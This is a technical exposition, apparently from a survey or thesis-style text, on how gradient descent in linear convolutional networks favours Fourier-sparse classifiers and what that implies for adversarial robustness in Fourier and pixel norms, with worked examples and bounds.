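The sum |û[k]|² + |v̂[k]|² is at least 2|ŵ[k]|, with equality when the two factors have the same magnitude. For a coefficient of 9, the sum is 82 if the factors are 9 and 1, but only 18 if both are 3. By Parseval's identity, adding these sums over all frequencies gives the total squared length of the layers. The smallest total squared length that can produce w is therefore exactly twice its Fourier-ℓ1 norm. Real filters can reach this minimum. If û[k] is the square root of |ŵ[k]|, and v̂[k] has the same magnitude and the phase of ŵ[k], then both have the mirror symmetry that real filters require.

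For a two-layer fully connected network, in which every unit has its own weight for every input, the same calculation gives twice the ℓ2 norm of w. Gradient descent is therefore biased toward the ℓ2 maximum-margin classifier, although both networks represent the same set of functions.

The cheapest-cost argument identifies the norm but doesn't prove convergence. Weights can satisfy the first-order conditions for u and v without minimizing anything in terms of w. Gunasekar and colleagues therefore prove the result for w directly. Their theorem for two layers makes these assumptions:

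1. The training data are linearly separable. The theorem covers almost all such datasets and almost all starting weights, so exceptions can exist but have probability zero under a continuous random choice.
2. Training minimizes the exponential loss by gradient descent on the full dataset, with steps below a limit set by the smoothness of the loss at the current weights.
3. The loss converges to zero.
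4. The weights of the layers converge in direction, and the resulting classifier has a positive margin on every training point.
5. The phase of each Fourier coefficient of w converges, even at frequencies whose share of w vanishes.
6. The gradient of the loss with respect to w converges in direction.

Under these assumptions, w converges in direction to a solution of the following problem:

minimize Σ |ŵ[k]| subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training point i.

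The last four assumptions describe how training turns out, so nobody can check them before training. In *A Unifying View on Implicit Bias in Training Linear Neural Networks*, Yun, Krishnan and Mobahi (2020) point to known examples in which gradient methods fail to reach a global minimum from certain starting weights. They recover the convolutional result with fewer convergence assumptions for gradient flow, which is the limit of gradient descent as the step size goes to zero. Gunasekar and colleagues expect their theorem to extend to the logistic loss and to convolutions that pad the image with zeros instead of wrapping around. They warn that filters narrower than the input can change the implicit bias.

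At the solution, some weighted sum z of the points yᵢxᵢ nearest the boundary, with non-negative weights, has Fourier coefficients of magnitude at most 1. The coefficient ŵ[k] can be non-zero only where |ẑ[k]| = 1, so the classifier uses only frequencies at which z is strongest. In the example with (4, 2, 1, −1), the only such frequency is zero.

The dynamics of training suggest how this comes about. Let g be the negative gradient of the loss with respect to w. Under gradient flow, an ordinary linear classifier changes ŵ[k] at the rate ĝ[k], while in the convolutional network the rate is

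(|û[k]|² + |v̂[k]|²) · ĝ[k].

Each frequency has its own learning rate, which increases as the layers put more weight on that frequency. The weights on frequencies with a strong signal grow, which makes them grow faster still, until they are much larger than the others.

### From the convolutional theorem to robustness

By Corollary 2 of Faghri and colleagues, gradient descent on a two-layer linear convolutional network converges in direction to a classifier that is maximally robust to Fourier-ℓ∞ perturbations, without adversarial training or a penalty. The theorem gives a limiting direction whose weights have the smallest Fourier-ℓ1 norm among classifiers with signed scores of at least 1. Because the Fourier-ℓ1 norm is dual to the Fourier-ℓ∞ norm, this minimum-norm classifier withstands the largest Fourier-ℓ∞ perturbations.

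Because the robust radius varies continuously with the direction of w, the network's robust radius approaches the best radius during training. The corollary does not bound how long this takes. If training stops at a finite loss, the network may classify all its training data correctly and still have a robust radius well below the best.

### How slowly the margin converges

The bound derived for steepest descent, R − (log n)/S, improves only as S, the distance the weights travel, grows. The norm of the exponential loss's gradient is at most the loss times the length of the longest input, and the loss falls at least as fast as exp(−R·S). Under plain gradient descent, the time needed to travel each additional unit of distance therefore grows exponentially with S, so S grows at most like the logarithm of training time t.

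A two-pixel example shows how training approaches the maximum ℓ2 margin. Let the point (1, 0) have label +1 and the point (0, −2) have label −1, and train an ordinary linear classifier by gradient flow on the sum of the two exponential losses, starting from zero. Each weight evolves independently, and the signed scores of the two points at time t are exactly log(1 + t) and log(1 + 4t). The maximum ℓ2 margin requires equal scores. The ratio of the scores approaches 1 only because both keep growing while their difference tends to log 4.

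| Training time t | Loss | Share of the best ℓ2 radius |
|---|---|---|
| 10³ | about 10⁻³ | 95.9% |
| 10⁶ | about 10⁻⁶ | 98.0% |
| 10¹² | about 10⁻¹² | 99.0% |

Halving the remaining gap requires squaring the training time. A classifier can therefore reach perfect training accuracy early and keep becoming more robust long after its loss is negligible.

Steps that don't shrink with the gradient avoid much of this delay. Li and colleagues restate bounds on the gap between the current and largest margins for full-batch normalized steepest descent. With step sizes proportional to 1/t, the gap shrinks at least as fast as n/log t. With step sizes proportional to 1/√t, the bound is (log t + n)/√t, which falls much faster. This agrees with the argument about distance, because steps of 1/t add up to about log t and steps of 1/√t to about 2√t.

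### Large starting weights delay the Fourier bias

Two-layer convolutional networks have a second source of delay, the size of the weights at the start of training. Under gradient flow, the difference |û[k]|² − |v̂[k]|² stays constant at every frequency. If c[k] denotes its value, the learning rate at frequency k equals

√(c[k]² + 4|ŵ[k]|²).

This rate is nearly constant while |ŵ[k]| is much smaller than half of |c[k]|. If c[k] also has the same magnitude at every frequency, the network behaves like an ordinary linear classifier and moves toward the ℓ2 maximum margin. The preference for few frequencies appears only when the coefficients of w outgrow the initial imbalance.

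The training set with (4, 2, 1, −1) and its negative allows an exact calculation. Let the filter start as (2α, 0, 0, 0), so that each of its Fourier coefficients has magnitude α, and let the final layer start at zero. Gradient flow then gives

|ŵ[k]| = (α²/2) · sinh(2τ|x̂[k]|),

where x is the positive training point and τ increases throughout training. For small τ the function sinh is close to linear, so w is nearly proportional to x and has 79% of the best Fourier-ℓ∞ radius, like the ℓ2 classifier. For large τ it is nearly exponential and the strongest frequency dominates. The table shows the share of the best Fourier-ℓ∞ radius when training stops at a given average loss.

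| Starting size α | Loss 10⁻² | Loss 10⁻⁶ | Loss 10⁻¹⁰⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 79% | 79% | 80% |
| 1 | 80% | 82% | 89% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 93% | 96% |
| 0.01 | 97% | 98% | 99% |

With α = 10, reaching 90% would require a loss near 10⁻¹⁷⁰⁰⁰, far below the smallest positive number that double-precision arithmetic can represent. The theorem still holds for this network because its limit doesn't depend on the starting size, but no feasible amount of training comes close to that limit.

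Moroshko and colleagues analysed this transition for diagonal linear networks, in which each layer multiplies every input by its own weight. By the product rule, a convolutional network is a diagonal network in the Fourier domain, although with complex numbers. For a network of depth D with starting weights of size α, they find that the ℓ2 behaviour ends at a loss of about exp(−C·α^D), for some constant C. With two layers, making the starting weights ten times larger multiplies the logarithm of that loss by a hundred. In their simulations, even very small problems gave solutions that matched neither the ℓ2 limit nor the sparse one at moderate starting sizes and ordinary training losses. They conclude that some of the theoretical limits appear only at losses far below 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

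Woodworth and colleagues showed that, for regression, making a diagonal network k times wider has the same effect as multiplying its starting weights by √k. A wide network can therefore develop the sparse bias later than a narrow one whose weights start at the same scale.

With the squared loss, training stops at finite weights that minimize the loss, so more training doesn't remove the influence of the starting weights. Yun and colleagues show that for a class of linear networks, the solution minimizes a quantity that ranges between a weighted ℓ1 norm and the ℓ2 norm, depending on the scale of the starting weights. The exact Fourier prediction therefore depends on a loss with an exponential tail.

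### Tests on synthetic data

Faghri and colleagues tested their corollaries on random data. They drew inputs with d = 100 numbers and one weight vector from a standard normal distribution, then labelled each input by the sign of its dot product with that vector. The ratio d/n, where n is the number of training points, took the values 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, so the training sets ranged from 100 points down to about 3. They trained with each method for up to 10,000 steps with three random seeds, and tuned each method's settings, trying learning rates from 0.00001 to 50.

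The main plots show robustness on the training points, measured by attacking each classifier with perturbations of increasing size and recording the largest size at which it still made no errors. A second set of plots uses the margin, computed directly, as the measure of robustness and compares it with the exact optimum from CVXPY, a library for convex optimization.

For the three spatial norms, the results matched the predictions. Coordinate descent and a small ℓ1 penalty gave the largest ℓ∞ radius, gradient descent and an ℓ2 penalty gave the largest ℓ2 radius, and sign gradient descent and an ℓ∞ penalty gave the largest ℓ1 radius. Adversarial training reached the same optimum when the researchers supplied the best radius in advance. Coordinate descent stopped slightly short of the exact solution, which the researchers attribute to the limited number of steps.

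The differences between methods grew with d/n, as one would expect, because fewer training points constrain the weights less, so the norm has more influence on the solution. A rough calculation for a single Gaussian point with 100 entries shows how large the differences can be. The best ℓ∞ radius is the point's largest absolute entry, typically around 2.7. Gradient descent produces weights proportional to the point, and their ℓ∞ radius is the sum of the squared entries divided by the sum of their absolute values, or about 100/80 = 1.25. This is less than half of the best ℓ∞ radius, although the weights are optimal in ℓ2.

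The results matched the convolutional prediction less closely. A linear classifier with an explicit Fourier-ℓ1 penalty matched the exact optimum for Fourier-ℓ∞ perturbations, but the two-layer convolutional network fell slightly short of it. Faghri and colleagues first attributed this gap to limited training time. Faghri's thesis, *Training Efficiency and Robustness in Deep Learning*, reports that the gap depended on the learning rate and the scale of the initial weights. Neither higher numerical precision nor checks of the Fourier scaling and the convolution code explained it. Tuning the weight scale closed the gap for d = 2, but a suitable scale was harder to find for d = 100.

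This pattern fits the theory of large starting weights, and the thesis calls it consistent with Yun and colleagues' observations. The thesis also leaves open the possibility that the original theorem may be missing a necessary condition. The experiments suggest that training tends toward the Fourier prediction, but they don't show that an ordinary training run at d = 100 reaches the maximally robust classifier. The clean match came from the explicit penalty, which tests the duality between the norms and does not depend on the implicit bias of convolutional networks.

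## What a Fourier margin implies for perturbations measured in pixels

Corollary 2 covers perturbations whose Fourier coefficients are all small, but limits on attackers usually apply to pixels. A classifier that uses only a few frequencies spreads its weights over much of the image, so many tiny pixel changes can add up to a large change in the score. This suggests that a two-layer linear convolutional network should resist Fourier-ℓ∞ perturbations but be fragile to spatial ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations. Faghri and colleagues proved the resistance to Fourier-ℓ∞ perturbations under the conditions of the convolutional theorem. The prediction of spatial fragility is true on some datasets and false on others, and its meaning depends on how we define "fragile".

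The bounds and examples below are original calculations from the definitions, except where a source is named. As in the previous section, b = 0.

### How the radii constrain each other

The formula for the Fourier transform and Parseval's identity limit how much the norms of a perturbation δ can differ. Its Fourier-ℓ∞ norm, F, is the magnitude of its largest Fourier coefficient.

- F is at most the Euclidean length of δ, because the squared magnitudes of all the coefficients add up to the squared length.
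- F is at most the ℓ1 norm divided by √d, because pixel m contributes at most |δ[m]|/√d to any coefficient.
- F is at most √d times the largest pixel change, because d pixels each contribute at most that change divided by √d.

In the other direction, a perturbation whose d Fourier coefficients each have magnitude at most F has Euclidean length at most √d·F, ℓ1 norm at most d·F, and a largest pixel change of at most √d·F.

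Suppose a classifier has Fourier-ℓ∞ radius r at some input. Any perturbation that changes the prediction has a Fourier coefficient of magnitude at least r, so the three bullet points give lower limits on its size in pixels. The smallest Fourier-ℓ∞ perturbation that changes the prediction also has a limited size in pixels, which gives upper limits on the size needed to change the prediction.

| Norm of the perturbation | Smallest possible radius | Largest possible radius | Range for d = 1,024 |
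|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | r | √d·r | r to 32r |
| ℓ1 | √d·r | d·r | 32r to 1,024r |
| ℓ∞ | r/√d | √d·r | r/32 to 32r |

None of these limits depends on the classifier being linear, so they also hold for the non-linear image classifiers that Faghri and colleagues attacked.

By the first row, the ℓ2 radius is never smaller than the Fourier-ℓ∞ radius, so a network that withstands every Fourier-ℓ∞ perturbation up to size 1.5 also withstands every ℓ2 perturbation up to that size. If "fragile to ℓ2" means having a smaller radius in ℓ2 than in Fourier-ℓ∞, no classifier can be robust in Fourier-ℓ∞ and fragile in ℓ2. But this comparison depends on how the transform is scaled. With NumPy's default transform, the Fourier-ℓ∞ radius would be √d times larger, and the ℓ2 radius would never exceed it.

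For a linear classifier, the radii by themselves are even less informative. In *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019) plotted the share of inputs that an attacker can get misclassified against perturbation size, and proved that changing the norm only stretches or compresses this curve when the classifier is linear. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) gives the stretching factor, the ratio of the two dual norms of w. The same argument covers Fourier norms, since the distance formula holds for any norm. An input twice as far from the boundary as another in Fourier-ℓ∞ is therefore also twice as far in ℓ2 and ℓ∞.

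A linear classifier's inputs thus have the same order of robustness in every norm. We can call the classifier fragile in a norm only by comparing it with other classifiers on the same data. Below, "fragile" means that the classifier reaches a small share of the best radius in that norm.

### Changing a few pixels

The ℓ1 row of the table contradicts a remark by Faghri and colleagues. They explain that, by Corollary 2, any perturbation that fools the network must exceed the network's Fourier-ℓ∞ radius at one or more frequencies. They add that perturbations with a small ℓ1 norm, which change only a few pixels, satisfy this condition.

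A perturbation with ℓ1 norm t has no Fourier coefficient larger in magnitude than t/√d, so the network must resist perturbations with a small ℓ1 norm. To change the prediction, the absolute pixel changes must add up to at least √d times the Fourier-ℓ∞ radius.

Faghri's thesis, *Training Efficiency and Robustness in Deep Learning*, rewords the remark in terms of the number of changed pixels, because such perturbations can have dense spectra. But a dense spectrum can consist entirely of small coefficients. Changing one pixel by h adds a coefficient of magnitude h/√d at every frequency. An attacker who may change only one pixel, but by any amount, can defeat any linear classifier that gives this pixel a non-zero weight, but needs a large change to do so.

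In one colour channel of a 32 × 32 image, with brightness from 0 to 1, changing a single pixel from black to white is a perturbation with Fourier-ℓ∞ norm 1/32 ≈ 0.0313, just below 8/255 ≈ 0.0314. A classifier with a Fourier-ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 on such a channel therefore resists every possible change to a single pixel.

### How small the shares can be

Suppose a classifier reaches R, the best Fourier-ℓ∞ radius on some dataset. Its ℓ2 radius is then at least R, by the table. No classifier has a Fourier-ℓ∞ radius above R, so the table also implies that no classifier has an ℓ2 radius above √d·R. The first classifier therefore has at least 1/√d of the best ℓ2 radius. The same reasoning gives at least 1/√d of the best ℓ1 radius and at least 1/d of the best ℓ∞ radius.

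These guarantees are weak, at about 3% in ℓ2 and ℓ1 and 0.1% in ℓ∞ for 1,024 pixels. The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ guarantees are nearly tight, as a dataset of two inputs shows. The first input is a single bright pixel of height √d, whose Fourier coefficients are all 1, plus a faint constant brightness that raises the coefficient at frequency zero to 1.01. This input has the label +1, and its negative has the label −1.

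The classifier with the smallest Fourier-ℓ1 norm now puts all its weight on frequency zero, where the input is strongest. Its ℓ2 radius is 1.01, while the best ℓ2 radius is the length of the input, about √d. Its ℓ∞ radius is 1.01/√d, while the best is the height of the bright pixel, also about √d. The classifier therefore achieves about 1/√d of the best ℓ2 radius and about 1/d of the best ℓ∞ radius.

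In practice, no network would reach this limit. By the formula for gradient flow in the previous section, the weight on frequency zero outgrows the others very slowly when the input is only 1% stronger there. With d = 64 and starting coefficients of size 0.1, the score would have to reach about 10⁸⁹ before half of the squared length of w lay at frequency zero. Large fragility at realistic losses requires a larger difference in input strength between one frequency and the others.

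### Few frequencies and many pixels

We expect these networks to be fragile in ℓ∞ because they are biased toward using few frequencies, and we can turn this into a bound. Suppose w has s non-zero Fourier coefficients. By the inverse transform, no entry of w exceeds, in magnitude, the sum of the coefficients' magnitudes divided by √d. By Cauchy–Schwarz and Parseval, that sum is at most √s‖w‖₂, so no entry of w exceeds √(s/d)‖w‖₂ in magnitude.

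The smallest ℓ2 perturbation that reaches the decision boundary is proportional to w. If its length is r₂, it changes no pixel by more than √(s/d)·r₂. An attacker with an ℓ∞ limit can use the same perturbation, so

ℓ∞ radius ≤ √(s/d) · ℓ2 radius.

For 1,024 pixels and a single cosine, s is 2 and the ℓ∞ radius is at most 4.4% of the ℓ2 radius. The smallest possible ratio for any classifier on that many pixels is 1/32, or 3.1%.

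The number of training points limits how many frequencies the network needs. Here a frequency means a wave with a given number of cycles, so it accounts for a mirror pair of coefficients, or for one coefficient at zero or d/2. On a separable training set of n points, some classifier with the smallest possible Fourier-ℓ1 norm uses at most n frequencies:

1. Take any classifier w with the smallest Fourier-ℓ1 norm among those with signed scores of at least 1. Write it as a sum of waves, one per frequency. Each wave has the phase that it has in w, a Fourier-ℓ1 norm of 1, and a non-negative coefficient. The Fourier-ℓ1 norm of w is then the sum of the coefficients.
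2. Keep the phases fixed and vary only the coefficients. The signed score of every training point is linear in them, so minimizing their sum while keeping all n scores at 1 or more is a linear program. Its minimum equals the norm of w, because the program only considers classifiers that were already allowed, and w is one of them.
3. A linear program with n constraints, in addition to the requirement that its variables be non-negative, has an optimal solution with at most n non-zero variables if it has an optimal solution at all.

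Such a classifier has at most 2n non-zero Fourier coefficients, so its ℓ∞ radius is at most √(2n/d) times its ℓ2 radius. Other classifiers with the same norm may use more frequencies, but this should be rare. Under the optimality condition of Gunasekar and colleagues, every frequency in the classifier imposes one equality on the n weights given to the training points, and these weights can generally satisfy at most n such equalities when the data are random.

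The bound is useful only when there are far fewer points than pixels. In Faghri and colleagues' synthetic tests with d = 100, the smallest training sets had about 3 points, for which the ℓ∞ radius is at most 24% of the ℓ2 radius. With 50 or more points, the bound gives no information. The same is true for a dataset such as CIFAR-10, which has tens of thousands of training images with 1,024 pixels per channel, unless the classifier happens to use far fewer frequencies than there are images.

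*Implicit Bias of Linear Equivariant Networks* (Lawrence, Georgiev and colleagues, 2021) describes the same trade-off for a broader class of networks, whose filters can also move by rotations, reflections or permutations. It uses an uncertainty principle that Roy Meshulam proved in 1992, which for ordinary convolutions reduces to the earlier counting rule for non-zero pixels and frequencies. But counting non-zero weights is not enough to bound a radius, because most of them could be tiny. The bound above also limits the sizes of the weights, and it implies the counting rule.

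Lawrence and colleagues trained three-layer linear networks on random inputs and on the handwritten digits 1 and 5 from MNIST. Networks whose convolutions included rotations and reflections ended with a smaller norm in the matching Fourier domain than ordinary convolutional or fully connected networks. In an example with the 60 symmetries of a regular 30-sided polygon, the weights were sparse in that domain and dense outside it. They plotted norms of the weights, not robust radii.

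Spread-out weights make a classifier fragile compared with its competitors only if some other classifier does much better on the same data. A single cosine has an ℓ∞ radius of about 1.11/√d times its ℓ2 radius. Weights drawn at random from a normal distribution, with no preference for any frequency, are hardly better, with a ratio of about 1.25/√d.

### A bright pixel with a faint ripple

An input for which another classifier does much better can be written down exactly. Let d = 64, and let every Fourier coefficient of x equal 1, except for a mirror pair at one odd frequency k, where both equal 1.5. In pixels,

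x[m] = (8 if m = 0, otherwise 0) + 0.125 · cos(2πkm/64).

The input is a bright pixel of height 8 with a ripple of amplitude 0.125 across the whole signal. Let x have label +1 and −x have label −1. The best radius in each norm is then the norm of x itself:

- Fourier-ℓ∞: 1.5
- ℓ2: √(62 + 2 · 2.25) = 8.15
- ℓ∞: 8 + 0.125 = 8.125
- ℓ1: 8 + 0.125 · 40.71 = 13.1

The number 40.71 is the sum of the absolute values of the cosine over all 64 pixels. It is the same for every odd k because multiplying the pixel index by an odd number only reorders the pixels.

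The classifier with the smallest Fourier-ℓ1 norm uses only the strongest frequency, so its weights are proportional to cos(2πkm/64). With these weights, the score of x is 8 + 0.125 · 32 = 12. The bright pixel contributes 8 and the ripple 4. Dividing 12 by each dual norm of the cosine gives the radii:

- Fourier-ℓ∞: the two coefficients have magnitude 4 each, so the radius is 12/8 = 1.5.
- ℓ2: the length is √32 = 5.66, so the radius is 2.12.
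- ℓ∞: the sum of absolute weights is 40.71, so the radius is 0.295.
- ℓ1: the largest weight is 1, so the radius is 12.

The ℓ2 maximum-margin classifier has weights proportional to x. The ℓ∞ maximum-margin classifier uses only pixel 0, where x is largest.

| Norm of the perturbation | Best radius | Smallest Fourier-ℓ1 (cosine) | ℓ2 maximum margin (x itself) | ℓ∞ maximum margin (pixel 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
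| Fourier-ℓ∞ | 1.50 | 1.50 (100%) | 1.02 (68%) | 1.02 (68%) |
| ℓ2 | 8.15 | 2.12 (26%) | 8.15 (100%) | 8.125 (99.6%) |
| ℓ∞ | 8.125 | 0.295 (3.6%) | 5.08 (63%) | 8.125 (100%) |
| ℓ1 | 13.1 | 12.0 (92%) | 8.18 (63%) | 8.125 (62%) |

Both halves of the prediction are true here. The cosine classifier is the most robust one possible against Fourier-ℓ∞ perturbations, but its ℓ∞ radius is only 3.6% of the best possible. An attacker can change its prediction by adding a square wave of height slightly more than 0.295 that follows the sign of the cosine at every pixel, flipped if necessary to push the score away from the correct label. The two inputs still differ by about 16 at pixel 0 after this change. The classifier that uses only pixel 0 has 28 times the ℓ∞ radius of the cosine classifier, but its Fourier-ℓ∞ radius is a third smaller.

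The numbers also agree with the bounds. The ℓ2 radius of 2.12 is larger than the Fourier-ℓ∞ radius of 1.5. The ℓ1 radius is √64 · 1.5 = 12, the smallest possible for that Fourier-ℓ∞ radius, but it is still 92% of the best. With s = 2, the sparsity bound limits the ℓ∞ radius to √(2/64) · 2.12 = 0.375. The cosine-shaped attack has this amplitude, and the square wave succeeds with a smaller one.

### How the profile changes during training

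Training converges slowly to the cosine classifier. The gradient flow formula from the previous section applies here too. If the filter starts with all 64 Fourier coefficients at magnitude α = 0.1 and the final layer starts at zero, the coefficients of w grow like sinh(2τ) at most frequencies and like sinh(3τ) at the strongest pair, where τ increases during training. The table shows what share of the best radius the network attains in each norm when training stops at a given loss.

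| Point in training | Fourier-ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very early | 68% | 100% | 63% | 63% |
| Loss 10⁻² | 71% | 90% | 20% | 65% |
| Loss 10⁻⁶ | 74% | 76% | 13% | 67% |
| Loss 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 82% | 46% | 6.6% | 75% |
| Limit | 100% | 26% | 3.6% | 92% |

The ℓ∞ radius falls long before the Fourier-ℓ∞ radius nears its maximum. By the time the loss reaches 10⁻⁶, the ℓ∞ radius has dropped from 5.08 to 1.08, while the Fourier-ℓ∞ radius has risen only from 1.02 to 1.10. This happens because a cosine with a modest amplitude adds a little weight to all 64 pixels, so the sum of absolute weights grows quickly even while most of the score still comes from the other frequencies.

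A network trained in the ordinary way on these data would therefore be as fragile to ℓ∞ perturbations as predicted, but less resistant to Fourier-ℓ∞ perturbations than predicted. A small ℓ∞ radius would not be enough to conclude that the network was close to maximally robust in Fourier-ℓ∞.

Larger starting weights delay both effects. With α = 10, the profile at a loss of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ still matches the first row to the nearest percent. The network would then be about as robust in ℓ∞ as an ordinary linear classifier trained by gradient descent.

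### Data on which the network is not fragile

Now suppose x is a pure cosine with no bright pixel, again with d = 64, an odd frequency and the opposite label for −x. The classifier with the smallest Fourier-ℓ1 norm uses the only frequency that x contains, so its weights are proportional to x. The ℓ2 maximum-margin classifier has the same weights. The network is therefore maximally robust in both Fourier-ℓ∞ and ℓ2.

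For a cosine of amplitude A, this classifier has an ℓ∞ radius of A · 32/40.71 = 0.79A, and the best possible is A. Its ℓ1 radius is also 79% of the best possible. The sparsity bound is correct, but it doesn't imply fragility, because the classes differ only by a small amount at every pixel. Even the best ℓ∞ radius is only 18% of the best ℓ2 radius, 5.66A.

On these data, the classifier specialized for ℓ∞ is the fragile one. To reach the best ℓ∞ radius, a classifier can put weight only on the two pixels where the cosine is highest and lowest. No matter how it divides its weight between them, it reaches at most 25% of the best ℓ2 radius and at most about 6% of the best Fourier-ℓ∞ radius.

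Random data lie between these two extremes. The example is again a typical Gaussian point with 100 entries, now with its negative in the other class. Its Euclidean length is about 10, and its largest Fourier coefficient has a magnitude of about 2.1. The table shows what share of the best radius the classifier with the smallest Fourier-ℓ1 norm reaches on each of the three kinds of data. Values for the random point are rough.

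| Input x, with −x in the other class | Squared length at the strongest frequency | Fourier-ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright pixel with a faint ripple, d = 64 | 7% | 100% | 26% | 3.6% | 92% |
| Typical random point, d = 100 | 9% | 100% | 30% | 12% | 26% |
| Pure cosine, d = 64 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 79% | 79% |

On the random point, the ℓ2 maximum-margin classifier reaches about 46% of the best radius in both ℓ∞ and ℓ1, so the Fourier classifier is worse than it in all three spatial norms. The Fourier classifier's ℓ1 radius is about 21, which satisfies the guarantee of at least √d times its Fourier-ℓ∞ radius, but its share of the best ℓ1 radius is low because other classifiers can reach about 80.

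The ℓ2 shares follow from the first column of percentages. For one input and its negative, the ℓ2 share is the square root of the fraction of the input's squared length at the strongest frequency. For the bright pixel with a ripple, this fraction is 4.5/66.5, so the ℓ2 share is 0.26.

For any separable training set, the frequencies a classifier uses limit its ℓ2 radius. Let D be the shortest weighted average of the points yᵢxᵢ, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. Its length is the best ℓ2 radius. If a classifier w gives every training point a signed score of at least m, then w·D is also at least m, because it is a weighted average of those scores. Only the part of D at the frequencies w uses contributes to w·D, so the classifier's ℓ2 radius is at most the length of that part. The ratio of this radius to the best one is at most the square root of the fraction of D's squared length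 at those frequencies. A network that uses few frequencies must therefore be fragile in ℓ2 when D is spread over many. When D is concentrated at the frequencies the network uses, the bound allows a large ℓ2 radius.

For ℓ∞, the height of the peaks in the data also matters. Under the sparsity bound, the share of the best ℓ∞ radius that the classifier attains is at most √(s/d) times the ratio of the best ℓ2 radius to the best ℓ∞ radius. This ratio is about 1 for the bright pixel, so the share is at most 18%. For the pure cosine, the ratio is 5.66, so the limit is exactly 100%.

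Lawrence and colleagues similarly note that one could construct tasks on which the preference for few frequencies helps or hurts accuracy, depending on whether the true classifier is sparse in frequency or in space. They expect the preference to help on natural images on a sphere, because a few low frequencies often describe such images well. This doesn't settle the question for robustness, since D depends on how the two classes differ near the boundary, and two images made mostly of low frequencies can differ mainly in fine detail.

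On some data, it is also impossible for a classifier to be highly robust in several norms at once. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) gives a task in which one feature usually equals the label and d others are noisy, each shifted toward the label by a small amount η proportional to 1/√d. A classifier that uses only the first feature withstands any ℓ∞ perturbation smaller than 1, but an ℓ1 perturbation of size 1 can defeat it. A classifier that adds up the noisy features withstands ℓ1 perturbations averaging up to about √d in size, but an ℓ∞ perturbation of only 2η defeats it.

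Adding up the noisy features uses only frequency zero, so the second classifier resembles the limit of a convolutional network on data with a strong average signal. The paper proves that the tension between ℓ∞ and ℓ1 robustness is inherent in the task. On such data, robustness in another norm may require a low ℓ∞ share, whatever the architecture.

The prediction of resistance is therefore a theorem, subject to the conditions on training, and it holds for almost every separable dataset. Whether the prediction of fragility holds depends on the data. Faghri and colleagues did not examine it in their synthetic tests, because they measured the convolutional network's robustness only against Fourier-ℓ∞ perturbations.

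## Deeper linear networks and more than two classes

Corollary 2 covers two layers and two classes. With more layers or more classes, the classifier is still linear and the data can still be separable, but the quantity that training favours no longer matches the norm that sets the robust radius. As before, the classifiers have no constant b.

### What an extra layer changes

A linear convolutional network with L layers has L − 1 circular convolutions and a final linear layer. The cost argument for two layers carries over. At each frequency, ŵ[k] is now a product of L coefficients, and the sum of their squares is smallest when each has magnitude |ŵ[k]|^(1/L). The smallest total squared length of the layers that can produce w is therefore

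L · Σ |ŵ[k]|^(2/L), summing over k.

With L = 2 this is twice the Fourier-ℓ1 norm. Raising the sum to the power L/2 gives the ℓ_{2/L} penalty, which, like a norm, doubles when w doubles. Gunasekar and colleagues prove that, under the assumptions of their two-layer theorem, training a network of any depth converges in direction to a classifier that satisfies the first-order conditions for minimizing this penalty while keeping every signed score at 1 or more (a first-order stationary point). Yun and colleagues reach the same conclusion for gradient flow without the usual convergence assumptions.

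By contrast, fully connected linear networks with a single output have the same ℓ2 bias as the two-layer network at every depth. The smallest total squared length of the weights that produce w is L · ‖w‖₂^(2/L), which increases with ‖w‖₂ for every depth L.

For L above 2, the convolutional penalty isn't a norm, because it violates the triangle inequality. The coefficient lists (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have an ℓ_{2/3} penalty of 1, but their sum (1, 1) has a penalty of 2^1.5 = 2.83. The penalty for spreading weight over several frequencies is therefore larger than under the ℓ1 norm, and the difference grows with depth.

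### A bound without optimality

The dual of such a penalty can still be defined as the largest value of w·δ over all w with penalty at most 1. The ℓ_{2/L} penalty of a list of coefficients is never smaller than its ℓ1 norm, so the lists with penalty at most 1 all lie inside the ℓ1 unit ball. They include every list whose only nonzero coefficient has magnitude 1, and the convex hull of those lists is the whole ℓ1 ball. A linear function has the same maximum over a set as over its convex hull, so the dual of the ℓ_{2/L} penalty is ℓ∞, just as for the ℓ1 norm.

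The reverse step fails because, although ℓ∞ has ℓ1 as its dual, no perturbation norm has the ℓ_{2/3} penalty as its dual. Every dual norm satisfies the triangle inequality, and this penalty does not. The Fourier coefficients of real weights also come in mirror pairs, except at frequencies zero and d/2, which need only one coefficient each. A pair of coefficients of magnitude a has an ℓ1 norm of 2a but a three-layer penalty of 2.83a, so deeper networks are further biased toward those two frequencies.

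One inequality survives all this. If the smallest signed score is 1, then

Fourier-ℓ∞ radius = 1 / (Fourier-ℓ1 norm of w) ≥ 1 / (ℓ_{2/L} penalty of w).

A small penalty guarantees some radius, but even the smallest penalty may not give the largest one. Faghri and colleagues note that the theorem behind their Corollary 3, which concerns vanishing explicit penalties, does not cover exponents below 1.

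### Three layers on four pixels

Let x = (17, 5, −7, 5)/12 have label +1 and −x have label −1. The Fourier coefficients of x are 5/6 at frequency zero, 1 at the mirror pair of frequencies 1 and 3, and 0 at frequency 2. Two classifiers give both points a signed score of 1. The constant classifier has weight 0.6 on every pixel, so its only nonzero Fourier coefficient is 1.2, at frequency zero. The cosine classifier has weights (0.5, 0, −0.5, 0), so its only nonzero coefficients are 0.5 at frequencies 1 and 3.

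| | Constant classifier | Cosine classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier-ℓ1 norm | 1.20 | 1.00 |
| ℓ_{2/3} penalty | 1.20 | 1.41 |
| Fourier-ℓ∞ radius | 0.83 (83%) | 1.00 (100%) |
| ℓ2 radius | 0.83 (51%) | 1.41 (86%) |
| ℓ∞ radius | 0.42 (29%) | 1.00 (71%) |
| ℓ1 radius | 1.67 (59%) | 2.00 (71%) |

The two-layer norm favours the cosine, which is maximally robust in Fourier-ℓ∞. The three-layer penalty favours the constant, which attains the minimum penalty on these data. A three-layer network that minimized its penalty would have a Fourier-ℓ∞ radius of 0.83 instead of 1.0 and would also be less robust in the spatial norms.

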